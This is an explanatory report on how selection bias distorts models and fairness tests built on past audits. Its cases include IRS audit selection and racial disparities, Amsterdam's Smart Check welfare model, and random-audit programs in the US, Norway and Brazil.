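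An office can raise its hit rate by auditing fewer returns. If it audited only 100 type A returns, all with the warning sign, the hit rate would rise from 27.5% to 50%, but it would find 50 violations instead of 110.

Some audits recorded as hits did not confirm a violation. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) examined the IRS division that audits refundable credits by mail. If a taxpayer doesn't answer the letters, or answers without enough proof, the IRS disallows the claim and records a change, as if it had found an error. Between fiscal 2017 and 2022, 25% to 36% of the audits chosen by the division's main selection program ended because the taxpayer never replied. Suppose that in 100 audits, 30 people never reply, 14 prove their claims and 56 turn out to be wrong. The official no-change rate would be 14%, but the rate among people who replied would be 20%.

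IRS officials told GAO that some people who don't reply are probably eligible, though earlier research did not suggest there were many. The division bases its audit plans partly on past results, so it could be steering audits towards people who don't answer letters. When the IRS piloted a new scoring model, the no-change rate fell, but the model also selected a high share of these unresolved cases.

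### Testing a model on past audits

Analysts usually test a model by training it on some of the labelled cases and comparing its predictions with the outcomes of the rest. This shows whether the model has merely memorised its training cases, but it does not detect selection bias, because the same examiners chose both the training cases and the test cases.

In the example, a model trained on half of the 400 audits would learn that type A is riskier than type B, and testing it on the other half would confirm this. The table compares the test results with the truth for a model that flags every type A return. The table's last row gives the AUC, a common accuracy score equal to the chance that the model scores a random violator above a random compliant case, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

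| Measure | On the 400 past audits | On all 10,000 returns |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged returns that break the rules | 41% | 9.5% |
| Violators that the model flags | 75% | 73% |
| Compliant returns that the model flags | 41% | 81% |
| AUC | 0.67 | 0.46 |

The model looks moderately useful in the test but is worse than guessing. Repeating the split many times, or testing on a later year's audits, would give the same misleadingly good result as long as examiners kept using the warning sign to choose type A returns. The test figures would be accurate only if the office used the model to re-sort cases that examiners had already picked.

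Tests on selected cases can also understate differences between groups. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, used 7,414 loan applications to an Australian bank, which had funded 44.9% of them. Because the outcomes of unfunded applications were unknown, the researchers simulated outcomes for all applicants and compared tests on everyone with tests on funded applicants only. For every method, tests on funded applicants understated the gap in predicted risk between applicants from poorer and richer regions. They also overstated the AUC of several models, including those trained only on funded loans. The simulated defaults depended only on recorded information, so these errors arose even without selection on unrecorded information.

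### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When Amsterdam residents apply for social assistance, staff pass doubtful applications to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The city spent several years developing a model called Smart Check to take over the staff's initial screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates such systems, draws on the city's code, documents and test results.

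The model used 15 features, which its entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, groups under housing, assets, income and earlier benefits. None recorded gender or nationality directly, although the developers knew that some features might act as proxies. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to investigation. In March 2022 a council of residents and interest groups advised the city to stop, partly because the model used year of birth. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the developers responded by removing potentially discriminatory variables.

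The model's training data came from past investigations, and staff had labelled more than half of those cases "investigation worthy". In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The label is a weaker judgement than a finding that the applicant broke the rules, and the city admitted that staff could interpret it differently.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flagged. This share was 17.7% for applicants without Dutch nationality, about 30% higher than the 13.7% for Dutch applicants. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. By contrast, caseworkers' own errors fell more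 on women than on men and, if anything, less on non-Dutch applicants than on Dutch ones.

Other measures gave different results for the same model. Among applicants who did not deserve investigation, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. But its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants (40%) than for non-Dutch applicants (33%). Together, these figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch counted as worth investigating. When these base rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise all these error measures. Both base rates were far above the 7% of applicants that caseworkers normally flagged, so the city was measuring fairness on an unusual set of applicants.

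The developers then reweighted the training data. Among the cases labelled worth investigating, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the opposite among the other cases. In the test data, the two groups' shares of wrong flags became almost equal. The correction widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, and the gap in how often a flag was wrong also grew.

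In mid-2023 the city ran the model on all incoming applications for a few months, and this time the results affected people. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. According to Lighthouse Reports, investigations rose, while the chance that an investigation was justified was barely different from under the old process. By contrast, the city reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving no applications screened the old way at the same time for comparison.

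In November 2023, an outside adviser, Hans de Zwart, recommended ending the project, arguing that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The alderman responsible stopped it that month because the city could not be sure of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed the following April.

Selection, the cutoff and the label could each have contributed to the failure. The cutoff is the best explanation for the extra investigations. Suppose half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of live applications did, and nothing else differed. An application scoring 0.56 would then have had about a 9% chance of deserving investigation, and the city would have needed a cutoff of about 0.94 for applications at the cutoff to have a 56% chance. Lighthouse Reports notes that raising the cutoff could easily have corrected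 the number of flags, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

Selection is a plausible explanation for the reversal. The developers tuned their correction until errors balanced in the test data. If those data exaggerated how often the model would wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants in live use, the correction would overshoot and move the errors to Dutch applicants. The pilot cannot confirm this, because the bias in its data might also reflect chance, a change in who applied, or the staff who judged the flags.

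Better sampling would not solve the separate problem of the subjective label. If caseworkers had been more willing to call a foreign applicant's file suspicious, the model would have learned to do the same, and a test that used the same labels would have counted the resulting flags as correct.

### The outcome test

Smart Check's developers compared errors between groups. An older method, the outcome test, compares hit rates and needs only the audited cases. The economist Gary Becker proposed judging discrimination by results. A bank that holds minority applicants to a higher standard will lend only to the safest of them, so their loans should default less often. Similarly, if an agency audits one group on weaker suspicion than another, its audits of that group should find violations less often.

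In 2001, John Knowles, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd compared how often police found drugs when they searched the cars of Black, white and Hispanic drivers on a Maryland highway. Black drivers made up about 18% of motorists but 63% of those searched. Searches found drugs on 34% of the Black drivers and 32% of the white ones, so the researchers found no sign of prejudice against Black drivers. The rate for Hispanic drivers was 11%, which suggested bias against them.

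The outcome test has a weakness called inframarginality. Discrimination concerns the risk threshold an agency applies, but a hit rate averages over everyone it audits, including people far above that threshold. Suppose an office audits every case with a risk above 20% in either group. In one group, the audited cases split evenly between 25% and 75% risk, so the hit rate is 50%. In the other, all the audited cases have a 25% risk, so the hit rate is 25%. The outcome test would indicate discrimination against the second group, although the office used the same threshold for both.

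Hit rates can also be equal when the office applies a double standard. Suppose the second group also contains cases at 50% risk, and the office audits only those while continuing to audit the first group's cases at 25% risk. Both groups would then have a hit rate of 50%, but the office would be stricter with the first group.

Knowles and colleagues argued that average success rates can be used in place of marginal ones. In their model, police search the drivers they think most likely to be carrying drugs, and drivers carry drugs less often if police search people like them more. This continues until everyone the police search is equally likely to be carrying drugs, so the average success rate equals the marginal one. The argument is weaker for taxes. Taxpayers would have to know roughly how likely an audit is for people like them, but the IRS keeps its formula confidential, and many wrong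 returns are honest mistakes that do not respond to audit rates.

Errors in the recorded outcomes can also make the test misleading. Suppose 40% of audited people in each of two groups broke the rules, but 20% of those audited in the first group and 40% in the second never answered the agency's letters. If the agency counts silence as a violation, it will record hit rates of 52% and 64%, and appear to be harder on the first group. IRS researchers found that Black taxpayers are less likely than others to reply. IRS officials told GAO they estimate that this overstates noncompliance about as much for Black taxpayers as for others. If they are right, the distortion in this comparison is small.

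### Estimating the threshold

Camelia Simoiu, Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel proposed the threshold test in 2017 to address the inframarginality problem. The test uses the share of each group that officers search and the share of those searches that succeed to estimate how risk varies within the group and how high the risk must be before officers search.

A simplified version shows how two figures can be enough. Suppose the risks in a group spread evenly between 0 and some maximum m, and the office audits everyone above a threshold t. The audited share s and the hit rate h are then

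s = (m − t)/m and h = (m + t)/2,

which gives t = 2h(1 − s)/(2 − s). If the office audits half of one group and finds violations in 30% of the audits, the threshold is 20%. If it audits a fifth of another group and finds violations in 22.5%, the threshold is again 20%. The outcome test would suggest bias against the second group, but the threshold test would correctly find a single standard.

The answer depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Simoiu and colleagues used a more flexible curve and limited how much it could vary between places, which let them estimate thresholds for many police departments together. In 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, they found that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers. They also found that inframarginality could make the outcome test misleading in practice. Like detection-controlled estimation, the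 threshold test estimates an unobserved quantity partly by assuming the shape of a curve, so it is worth checking the estimates with other shapes. The test also assumes that officers judge risk correctly. To use it, a tax office would need a record of every return that its examiners considered, including those they set aside.

### Fairness measures that need the missing outcomes

Many fairness measures depend on the outcomes of unaudited cases, which are not observed. One common measure, equality of opportunity, requires an agency to audit the same share of violators in each group. An analyst with only audit records cannot test this. Every violator in those records was audited, so the calculated share is 100% for each group, however unfair the selection was.

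Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that, for this measure and two others, equality among selected cases does not guarantee equality in the whole population. A second measure compares the rate of the outcome between groups. In the 10,000-return example, the two types' hit rates would match if examiners favoured the warning sign equally in both, even though the true rates differ. A decision rule that learns to equalise the visible rates can therefore hide a real difference between the groups.

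An agency could fill the gaps with a model's predictions, but the predictions bring their own error. For this second measure, Valdrighi and colleagues show that

measured gap = true gap + (u1ε1 − u0ε0),

where u is the share of a group without a recorded outcome and ε is the average amount by which the model overpredicts for those cases. The subscripts mark the two groups. Suppose the office predicts each type's hit rate for its unaudited returns. The measured gap is then 27 points, while the true gap is −4.5 points. The error term is the 31.5-point error in type A's hit rate, because type B's predictions are right on average.

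The formula also shows that errors can cancel. If the predictions are too high by the same amount in both groups, and the agency audits the same share of each, the measured gap is correct. The researchers use the formula to show that, for this measure, the true gap stays within a given tolerance if the measured gap and the error term are each within half that tolerance. The agency can't observe the error term, so they estimate a limit on it by reweighting cases that earlier decisions selected. Their algorithm also rewards decisions that reveal more outcomes. In partly simulated tests, it came close to the fairness and performance of a decision-maker that could see every outcome. The method assumes that selection depends only on recorded information, so examiners who chose cases using unrecorded details, such as a boat in the driveway, would undermine the guarantee.

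### Audits of Black taxpayers in the United States

Random audits offer a more direct way around the missing outcomes. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) used them in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, along with data on about 148 million returns and 780,000 operational audits. They had nearly 72,000 random audits, and they estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

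The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability q that each filer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. Their 2024 working paper (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024)) explains how they bounded the gap. The first method weights each return by q when averaging audit rates. The second fits a straight line to audits against q. Write Δ for the true gap in audit rates, D for being audited and R for being Black. In large samples, the two methods give

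Δ1 = Δ − E[Cov(D, R | q)]/Var(R) and Δ2 = Δ + E[Cov(D, q | R)]/Var(q).

The lower estimate, 0.81 percentage points, is too low if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than other taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The higher estimate, 1.34 points, is too high if, among people of the same race, the IRS more often audits those with names and neighbourhoods more typical of Black Americans, perhaps because they are poorer. Both conditions held among about 2.5 million taxpayers matched to North Carolina voter records, which include race. The true gap in audit rates should therefore lie between the two estimates, both of which exceed the overall audit rate of about 0.5%.

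In the main breakdown, differences among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit account for 70% to 73% of the total racial gap in audit rates, but the share ranges from 32% to 83% under other reasonable breakdowns. The IRS audited Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as other claimants, although the selection is largely automatic and does not use race.

The gap might simply have reflected more underreporting by Black claimants. Operational audits alone could not settle this, so Elzayn and colleagues combined them with random audits through Bayes' rule. For underreporting of amount k,

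P(D = 1 | R, k) = P(k | D = 1, R) × P(D = 1 | R) / P(k | R).

The first factor is estimated from operational audits and the denominator from random audits. Black claimants underreported more on average, but within every band of underreporting, the IRS still audited them more often than other claimants.

The researchers then treated the claimants in the random audits as a whole population and simulated different rules for choosing 1.45% of them, the actual audit rate for claimants:

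| Rule | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underreporting per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Largest true underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |
| Largest predicted underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Largest true credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Largest predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |

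The gap reverses when the rule targets all underreported tax instead of overclaimed credits. Many of the largest errors come from business owners who hide so much income that they appear to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Credit overclaims more often involve a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, an error found on 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others'. The researchers conclude that the IRS's choice to focus on credits is an important cause of the gap. The IRS's formula is confidential, so this conclusion depends on how closely the results of their simulated credit rule resemble the IRS's.

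Prediction seems to widen the gap, since the rule based on predicted credit overclaims selects more Black claimants than the one based on true overclaims. This suggests that the available data predict overclaims differently by race. Changing the target would also cost more. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants, and the new rule would raise such claimants' share of audits from 3% to 93%.

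An outcome test might not have detected this problem. If the agency counts an overclaimed credit as a hit, its audits can have similar hit rates for both groups even if it neglects a more expensive kind of error that is more common in one group.

### What the IRS changed

IRS Commissioner Danny Werfel told a Senate committee chairman in May 2023 that the agency's initial findings supported the existence of a disparity. In a letter to Congress that September, *Commissioner Werfel Letter On Audit Disparity Issues* (2023), he promised substantially fewer postal audits of refundable credits in fiscal 2024. The IRS had also changed how its risk scores used information about where children live, and was piloting two other ways of selecting cases.

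In April 2024 GAO reported that some risk scores in the main selection program for refundable credits varied by sex and had not changed since 2001. A second model, used from 2009 until 2024, applied 44 rules to predict whether an audit would lead to a change. Under some conditions it scored a return lower than another that had triggered fewer of the same rules. GAO did not measure how much either feature affected who got audited. It also found that the program relied on a federal child-support database that the IRS had judged in 2011 to be too unreliable for freezing refunds without an audit. The IRS agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations, including calculating the no-change rate with and without unanswered audits and checking the program for demographic bias.

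IRS researchers traced some of the disparity to missing data. The IRS uses Social Security birth records to help check whether a child is related to the person claiming the credit, but these records more often lack parents' details for Black taxpayers, especially unmarried parents. The Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) says the IRS had made significant progress in filling these gaps and had introduced a new risk-scoring system. But the committee could not tell from the available data whether the changes would reduce the disparity.

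More recent figures break audits down by income, not race. In September 2026, Hood reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits still fell overwhelmingly on the richest and poorest taxpayers, and that middle-income earners were the least likely to be audited. Staff losses may make it harder for the IRS to move away from cheap postal audits. According to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*, audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025, as the agency lost thousands of auditors and other staff.

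### Audits and income

Black and colleagues also used the random audits to avoid selective labels when studying income. In those audits, the share of taxpayers who misreport rises with income, and the average amount misreported is highest in the top tenth of earners. But in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners more often than every income group except those reporting nearly $1 million.

Replacing simple models with more flexible ones that predicted whether a return was wrong improved accuracy but moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Predicting the dollar amount of the error instead moved audits towards high-income taxpayers and raised more revenue. The two targets can rank the same returns in opposite orders. For example, a return with a 90% chance of a $500 error ranks above one with a 40% chance of a $20,000 error on the probability of an error, but below it on expected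 error ($450 against $8,000).

Standard techniques for equalising error rates across income groups reduced some of the disparities but also sharply reduced revenue. Choosing audits by the revenue they would bring in per dollar of examiners' time concentrated almost all audits on lower-income taxpayers, whose postal audits are cheap.

Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, reach a different conclusion about what audits yield. They estimate that an extra dollar spent on auditing people in the top tenth of incomes yields more than $12, compared with $5 for people in the bottom half. Black and colleagues rank individual tax returns by their predicted yield, while Boning and colleagues estimate what spending on each income group brings in. An agency that judges audits only by their immediate yield per hour could therefore neglect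 the group where extra spending brings in the most. Random audits miss much of the evasion at the highest incomes, so a model trained on them probably still assigns too few audits to the very top.

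## Random audits

Random audits remove hidden selection because nothing an examiner notices can affect which cases the agency checks. If the office in the 10,000-return example picks 200 type A returns at random, about 20 of them will carry the warning sign, the same 10% as among all type A returns, even if nobody knows that the sign matters. Apart from chance, the violation rate among audited cases, m1, then equals the rate among unaudited cases, m0, and the error (1 − e)(m1 − m0) is zero.

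Random audits remove selection bias only if the agency completes the audits it selects. If examiners drop selected cases that look dull or difficult, the recorded outcomes again depend on their judgement.

### The Horvitz-Thompson estimator

An agency can give some cases a better chance in the lottery than others, as long as it knows each chance and corrects for it. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the standard correction in 1952. Write p for a case's known audit probability and y for what an audit of it would find, either a 1 for a violation or an amount of tax. With N cases in the population, the estimated average is

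estimate = (1/N) × the sum of y/p over all audited cases.

The proof that this is right on average takes two steps. With D equal to 1 for audited cases and 0 for the rest, the same estimate is a sum over every case:

estimate = (1/N) × the sum of D × y/p over all N cases.

Only D depends on the lottery, and its average over many repeated lotteries is p. Replacing D with p cancels the p in the denominator and leaves (1/N) times the sum of y, which is the true average, so the estimator is unbiased. The proof requires no theory about who breaks the rules, only that every p is above zero.

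Suppose the office audits 100 randomly chosen returns of each type. The chance of an audit is 1 in 80 for type A and 1 in 20 for type B, so each violation found counts as 80 in type A and 20 in type B. On average the office finds 9.5 violations in type A and 14 in type B, so the weighted estimate averages 9.5 × 80 + 14 × 20 = 1,040, the true number of violations. Without the weights, the estimated violation rate would average 23.5/200 = 11.75% instead of 10.4%, because type B makes up half of the audits but only a fifth of the returns.

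Unbiased estimates can still be far off in any one year. If the agency draws each case independently, the variance of the estimate is

(1/N²) × the sum of y²(1 − p)/p over all cases.

A case adds most to the variance when its outcome y is large and its audit probability p is small. An agency that measures unpaid tax should therefore audit returns with a higher probability when the unpaid amount could be large.

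### What the lottery costs

The two types differ by 4.5 percentage points (14% against 9.5%). With n random audits of each type, the standard error of the measured gap is the square root of (0.095 × 0.905 + 0.14 × 0.86)/n. The table shows how this error affects an office's ability to tell which type is riskier.

| Random audits of each type | Standard error of the gap | True gap in standard errors | Chance of ranking A above B | Chance of a significant result |
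|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 points | 1.0 | 16% | 17% |
| 400 | 2.3 points | 2.0 | 2% | 51% |
| 800 | 1.6 points | 2.8 | under 1% | 80% |

With 100 audits of each type, the office would put the types in the wrong order about one time in six. With 400 of each, it would usually get the order right, but would have only a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. Raising that chance to 80% would take 1,600 audits in total, four times as many as the office does in a year.

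The office also finds 63 fewer violations to correct when it chooses 200 type A returns at random instead of mostly by the warning sign.

### The US National Research Program

The IRS has run the best-documented random audits. In 2003, according to GAO's *Tax Administration* (2003), it was auditing about 47,000 randomly selected individual returns for tax year 2001 to replace its last detailed compliance study, which dated from the late 1980s. These audits were the first round of the National Research Program.

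TIGTA's *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) describes how the IRS selected returns for random audits for tax years 2017 and 2019. The IRS divided individual returns into 88 strata, or groups, by features such as reported income and business activity. It set each stratum's audit probability by dividing the number of audits it wanted by the number of returns it expected. For 2017 the probabilities ran from 1 in 58,692, in the largest stratum of about 66 million returns, to 1 in 138. As returns arrived each week, a program gave each one a random number between 0 and 1 and selected it if the number did not exceed the stratum's probability. Each return selected from the largest stratum represents 58,692 returns, so a $10,000 error on one of them would add about $587 million to the estimated national total.

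The random numbers come from a "seed", a starting number that always produces the same sequence, so anyone who has it can repeat the draw. In 2022, news reports questioned whether selection was really random after the program had audited James Comey and Andrew McCabe, two former FBI leaders who had clashed with President Trump. The IRS then had a contractor who had not worked on the original draws repeat part of them, and TIGTA found that the contractor's files matched the originals. But the IRS had cut each original sample from more than 10,900 returns to 4,000 for lack of staff, and it did not record the seeds for the cut beforehand. Someone could in principle have tried seeds until particular taxpayers stayed in the sample. TIGTA found no misconduct, and Accounting Today's *Comey and McCabe weren't targeted for tax audits, TIGTA finds* reports that it later concluded that random selection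 had led to both men's audits. An agency can easily avoid such doubts by registering the seed before the draw.

Examiners in the program check nearly every line of a return, whereas operational audits concentrate on a few issues. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), the program's results are mainly used to estimate the individual part of the tax gap and to train DIF, the older score that ranks returns for audit. Operational audits are used for neither. Because the audits DIF prompts do not retrain it, DIF avoids the feedback loop described earlier, but it still cannot learn about violations that the random audits miss.

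Random audits also reveal errors that targeted audits rarely look for. In the samples for 2014 and 2015, examiners found that 28% of sole proprietors had reported their business income correctly, about 65% had understated it by an average of $13,500, and 7.5% had overstated it by an average of about $3,500. The percentages are precise to within 0.2 points, according to GAO, but the dollar averages have margins of error as large as 28% because a few very large errors strongly affect them.

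### A shrinking sample and an AI-drawn one

The program has shrunk by about nine tenths since it began:

| Tax year | Returns in the sample | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | First round |
| 2006 | 12,800 | The IRS began combining three years of data |
| 2007–2015 | 12,500–14,200 | Little |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Only returns needed to measure errors in tax credits |
| 2017–2018 | 4,000 | New design for a smaller examination staff |
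| 2019 | 8,000 | Half drawn the old way, half with AI models |
| 2020 | 1,500 | AI-drawn only, because of the pandemic backlog |
| 2021 | 4,000 | AI-drawn only |

The AI method begins with the same broad groups as before. Models then score each return by its predicted risk and the likely change in tax. The IRS divides the returns into subgroups by how much they could reveal about new or rarely seen violations, and draws a first sample of 1,500 at random from these subgroups. Every return has some chance of selection, so the IRS can still weight the results by the audit probabilities. A second sample contains 2,500 returns for which the models predict a large change in tax. Audits of this second sample show what the highest-risk returns contain, but they can't represent the returns that the models score low.

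GAO reviewed the IRS's new method in 2024 and found that the agency had dropped the old one after tax year 2019 without first evaluating its replacement. The IRS had no targets for judging success, and several technical documents were drafts or contradicted each other. The documents also did not explain how to split the data, so an analyst could not have used them to rerun the models. An incomplete record matters more here than in most software projects, because estimates based on random selection depend on knowing exactly how the selection was done.

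The IRS agreed with the criticism and has addressed much of it. According to GAO's list of open recommendations, by August 2025 the agency had documented the models' design and how to run and update them. It had also written an evaluation plan, part of which was unfinished, and had paused work on a process for validating the models because of other priorities. GAO reported in March 2026 that the research office that runs the program had lost 63 employees who had worked on AI.

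No recent tax gap estimate shows how well the new samples work. The projections for 2020 and 2021 mostly reuse compliance rates from 2014 to 2016. The latest figure, published in October 2024, put the gap at $696 billion for 2022. *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* (Bell, 2026), a tax blogger's summary of New York Times reporting, says the delayed update was due in autumn 2025. In late September 2026, GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) still used 2022 as the most recent year with an estimate of the total tax owed.

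### Combining the lottery with targeted audits

Running random and targeted audits separately wastes information, because random audits could also help find unpaid tax and targeted audits could help measure it. Henderson and colleagues, some of them IRS researchers, tested whether one selection rule could do both. They treated each year's random audit sample from 2006 to 2014 as if it were the whole population. Every return in a sample had an audit result, so they could calculate what any rule would have found.

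In each simulated year, a rule could select 600 of roughly 11,000 returns for audit. Results arrived after a delay, so the choices for 2008 could use outcomes from 2006 but not 2007, and the audits in the first two years were random. A random forest predicted the audit adjustment from 500 items on the return. After each year, the rule also had to estimate the average adjustment across the whole population. The simulation ran 20 times on different subsamples.

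Their new rule, adaptive bin sampling, works as follows:

1. The model predicts the adjustment for every return.
2. The agency audits the returns with the highest predictions for certain. In the two best versions these used up 480 of the 600 audits.
3. A formula converts the predictions into weights without changing their order. One version is 1/(1 + e^(−α(r − κ))), where r is a return's prediction, scaled to a fixed range, and κ is the 600th-highest prediction. A small α makes the weights nearly equal, and a large α favours the riskiest returns.
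4. The agency sorts the returns into bins with similar weights.
5. Each bin's chance of selection is its average weight divided by the sum of the averages. The agency can set a minimum, such as 2.5%, so that low-risk bins keep a reasonable chance.
6. For each of the 120 remaining audits, the agency draws a bin using these chances and then a return from that bin at random.

A return's audit probability is 120 times its bin's chance of selection, divided by the number of returns in the bin. The agency uses this probability in the Horvitz-Thompson formula. Returns that are certain to be audited have a probability of 1, so each has a weight of 1.

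In the 10,000-return example, the rule would correct the estimates of the office that stopped auditing type B. That office recorded violation rates of 9.5% for type A and, wrongly, 7% for type B. Suppose it treats each type as a bin, uses the recorded rates as weights and selects no returns with certainty. Type A's chance is 9.5/16.5 = 58%, so about 230 of the 400 audits go to type A and 170 to type B. If examiners now miss no violations, they find about 22 in type A and 24 in type B. Dividing these counts by the audit probabilities gives 760 and 280, the true totals, although the model ranked the types in the wrong order. The 46 violations also exceed the 38 that the office would find by auditing only type A.

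In the simulation on real returns, the main rules compared as follows:

| Rule | Tax found, 2006–2014 | Average error of the population estimate | Spread of the estimate (standard deviation) | Audits with under $200 of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: always the highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 10% random, 90% greedy | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Bin sampling, tuned for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
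| Bin sampling, tuned for precision | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Fully random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Bin sampling brought in about 5% less revenue than the greedy rule, a difference that could be due to chance, and removed almost all of the bias. It found more than three times as much tax as a full lottery.

The 0.4% is an average over many runs, and the estimate for a single year could be far off. Counting bias and spread together, the typical error was 34% for the revenue version of bin sampling, 21.5% for the greedy rule and 10.5% for the mix with 10% random audits. An agency that wanted only a best guess for one year would have done better with the mix. It could not know this in practice, because the mix estimates the population with the model's predictions, and measuring their bias requires a good random sample. Averaging over several years reduces spread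 but not bias. According to Henderson and colleagues, unbiasedness is a policy priority at the IRS, and model-based estimates that cannot guarantee it are unacceptable for many public uses.

### Why greedy selection did so well

The greedy rule found the most tax even though it never set out to explore, meaning to audit cases for the sake of learning about them. In the two-type example the same rule can get stuck for good. Several features of the simulation protected it:

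- Its model made many mistakes. Adjustments are hard to predict, so the returns it picked included many that a lottery might have picked, and their outcomes taught it about ordinary taxpayers.
- Filers' incomes and deductions changed from year to year, as did the mix of taxpayers in the IRS's samples, so the highest-scoring returns were not always of the same kind.
- It began with two years of random audits, 1,200 in all, which is a better start than most agencies' records provide.
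- With 500 items on each return, an audit of one kind of taxpayer also improves predictions for others who share some of those items. The two-type office learns nothing about type B from auditing type A.

Henderson and colleagues warn that a greedy rule may explore too little in a larger population. A rule that favours uncertain cases did better than the greedy one in a test on US survey data, where they predicted people's incomes and the population changed less over time. The simulation also had no hidden selection, since every outcome came from a random audit.

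Targeted audits also seem to be useful training data. A model trained only on random audits found $1.3 million to $6.2 million less than one also trained on the audits it had chosen. DIF is trained only on random audits, so the IRS may be losing revenue for the same reason, though the researchers say that adding targeted audits would require careful correction for their bias.

### Models trained on random audits in Norway and Brazil

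Norway's tax administration ran random audits to train a model for choosing whom to audit. According to *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2019), in 2013 the administration identified about 310,000 people who had claimed deductions above a confidential amount on one or two of 29 items. It audited 15,000 of them at random and found improper claims in about 20% of cases. It then trained the model on the results, using about 50 characteristics of each taxpayer. For tax year 2014 it audited the 6,500 people whose scores were above a cutoff, and it has since chosen the people with the highest scores each year.

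Among randomly audited people, auditors corrected only about 5% of those in the lowest quarter of the score's range and more than 40% of those in the highest. This comparison may make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the model was trained on the same audits. The model also provides no information about people who claimed smaller deductions, because they could not be selected for these audits.

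The lottery also shows that ordinary records would have been misleading. The average correction was 55,726 kroner among people outside the lottery whose returns the administration corrected after routine computer flags, and 37,860 kroner among corrected people in the lottery group. A model trained on the flagged cases would have learned from errors averaging about 47% larger than those in the lottery group.

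For years, Brazil chose municipalities for anti-corruption audits by lottery. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anti-Corruption Policy* (2021), Elliott Ash, Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni trained a model to predict from a municipality's budget whether auditors would find corruption, and tested it on municipalities left out of the training data. In their simulations, auditing the municipalities with the highest scores would detect almost twice as many corrupt ones as the same number of random audits, and the gain was similar when they equalised audit rates across political parties. The comparison is credible because the lottery had produced outcomes for both low-scoring and high-scoring municipalities. But if Brazil replaced its lottery entirely with the model, it would lose the data for checking whether officials had moved corruption to parts of the budget that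 the model overlooks.

### Objections to random audits

The most serious objection is that random audits burden people who have done nothing wrong. In the IRS simulation, out of 600 audits a year, about 100 more ended with little or no change under fully random selection than under the greedy rule. A line-by-line examination is also more intrusive than a letter about a single item. But few people are affected, since a sample of 4,000 is less than 1% of the audits that the IRS closed in fiscal 2025. Operational audits burden compliant people too, and random audits help an agency find out whether it spreads that burden fairly, as they did in the study of racial disparities.

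Norway's experience suggests that agencies can reduce the burden random audits place on taxpayers. Its auditors first checked each claim against information they already had, and wrote to the taxpayer only if that did not settle the claim. Most people whose claims were in order never learned of the audit. This method works for deductions that other records can confirm, but less well for cash income.

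Lost revenue is a weaker objection to random audits where audits change later behaviour. Over the next four years, the Norwegians in the lottery group claimed on average 6,707 kroner less in deductions than comparable people outside it, on top of the roughly 4,500 kroner per person that the audits themselves had corrected. At Norway's 23% tax rate, the two effects together raised roughly 2,600 kroner of tax per audit, and each audit cost the administration about 1,330. That average is for people with large claims, and the later effect was close to zero among those with the lowest scores, so it does not show that auditing everyone at random would pay for itself. Henderson and colleagues add that audits need some randomness to deter evasion, because people who knew they would never be audited might stop complying.

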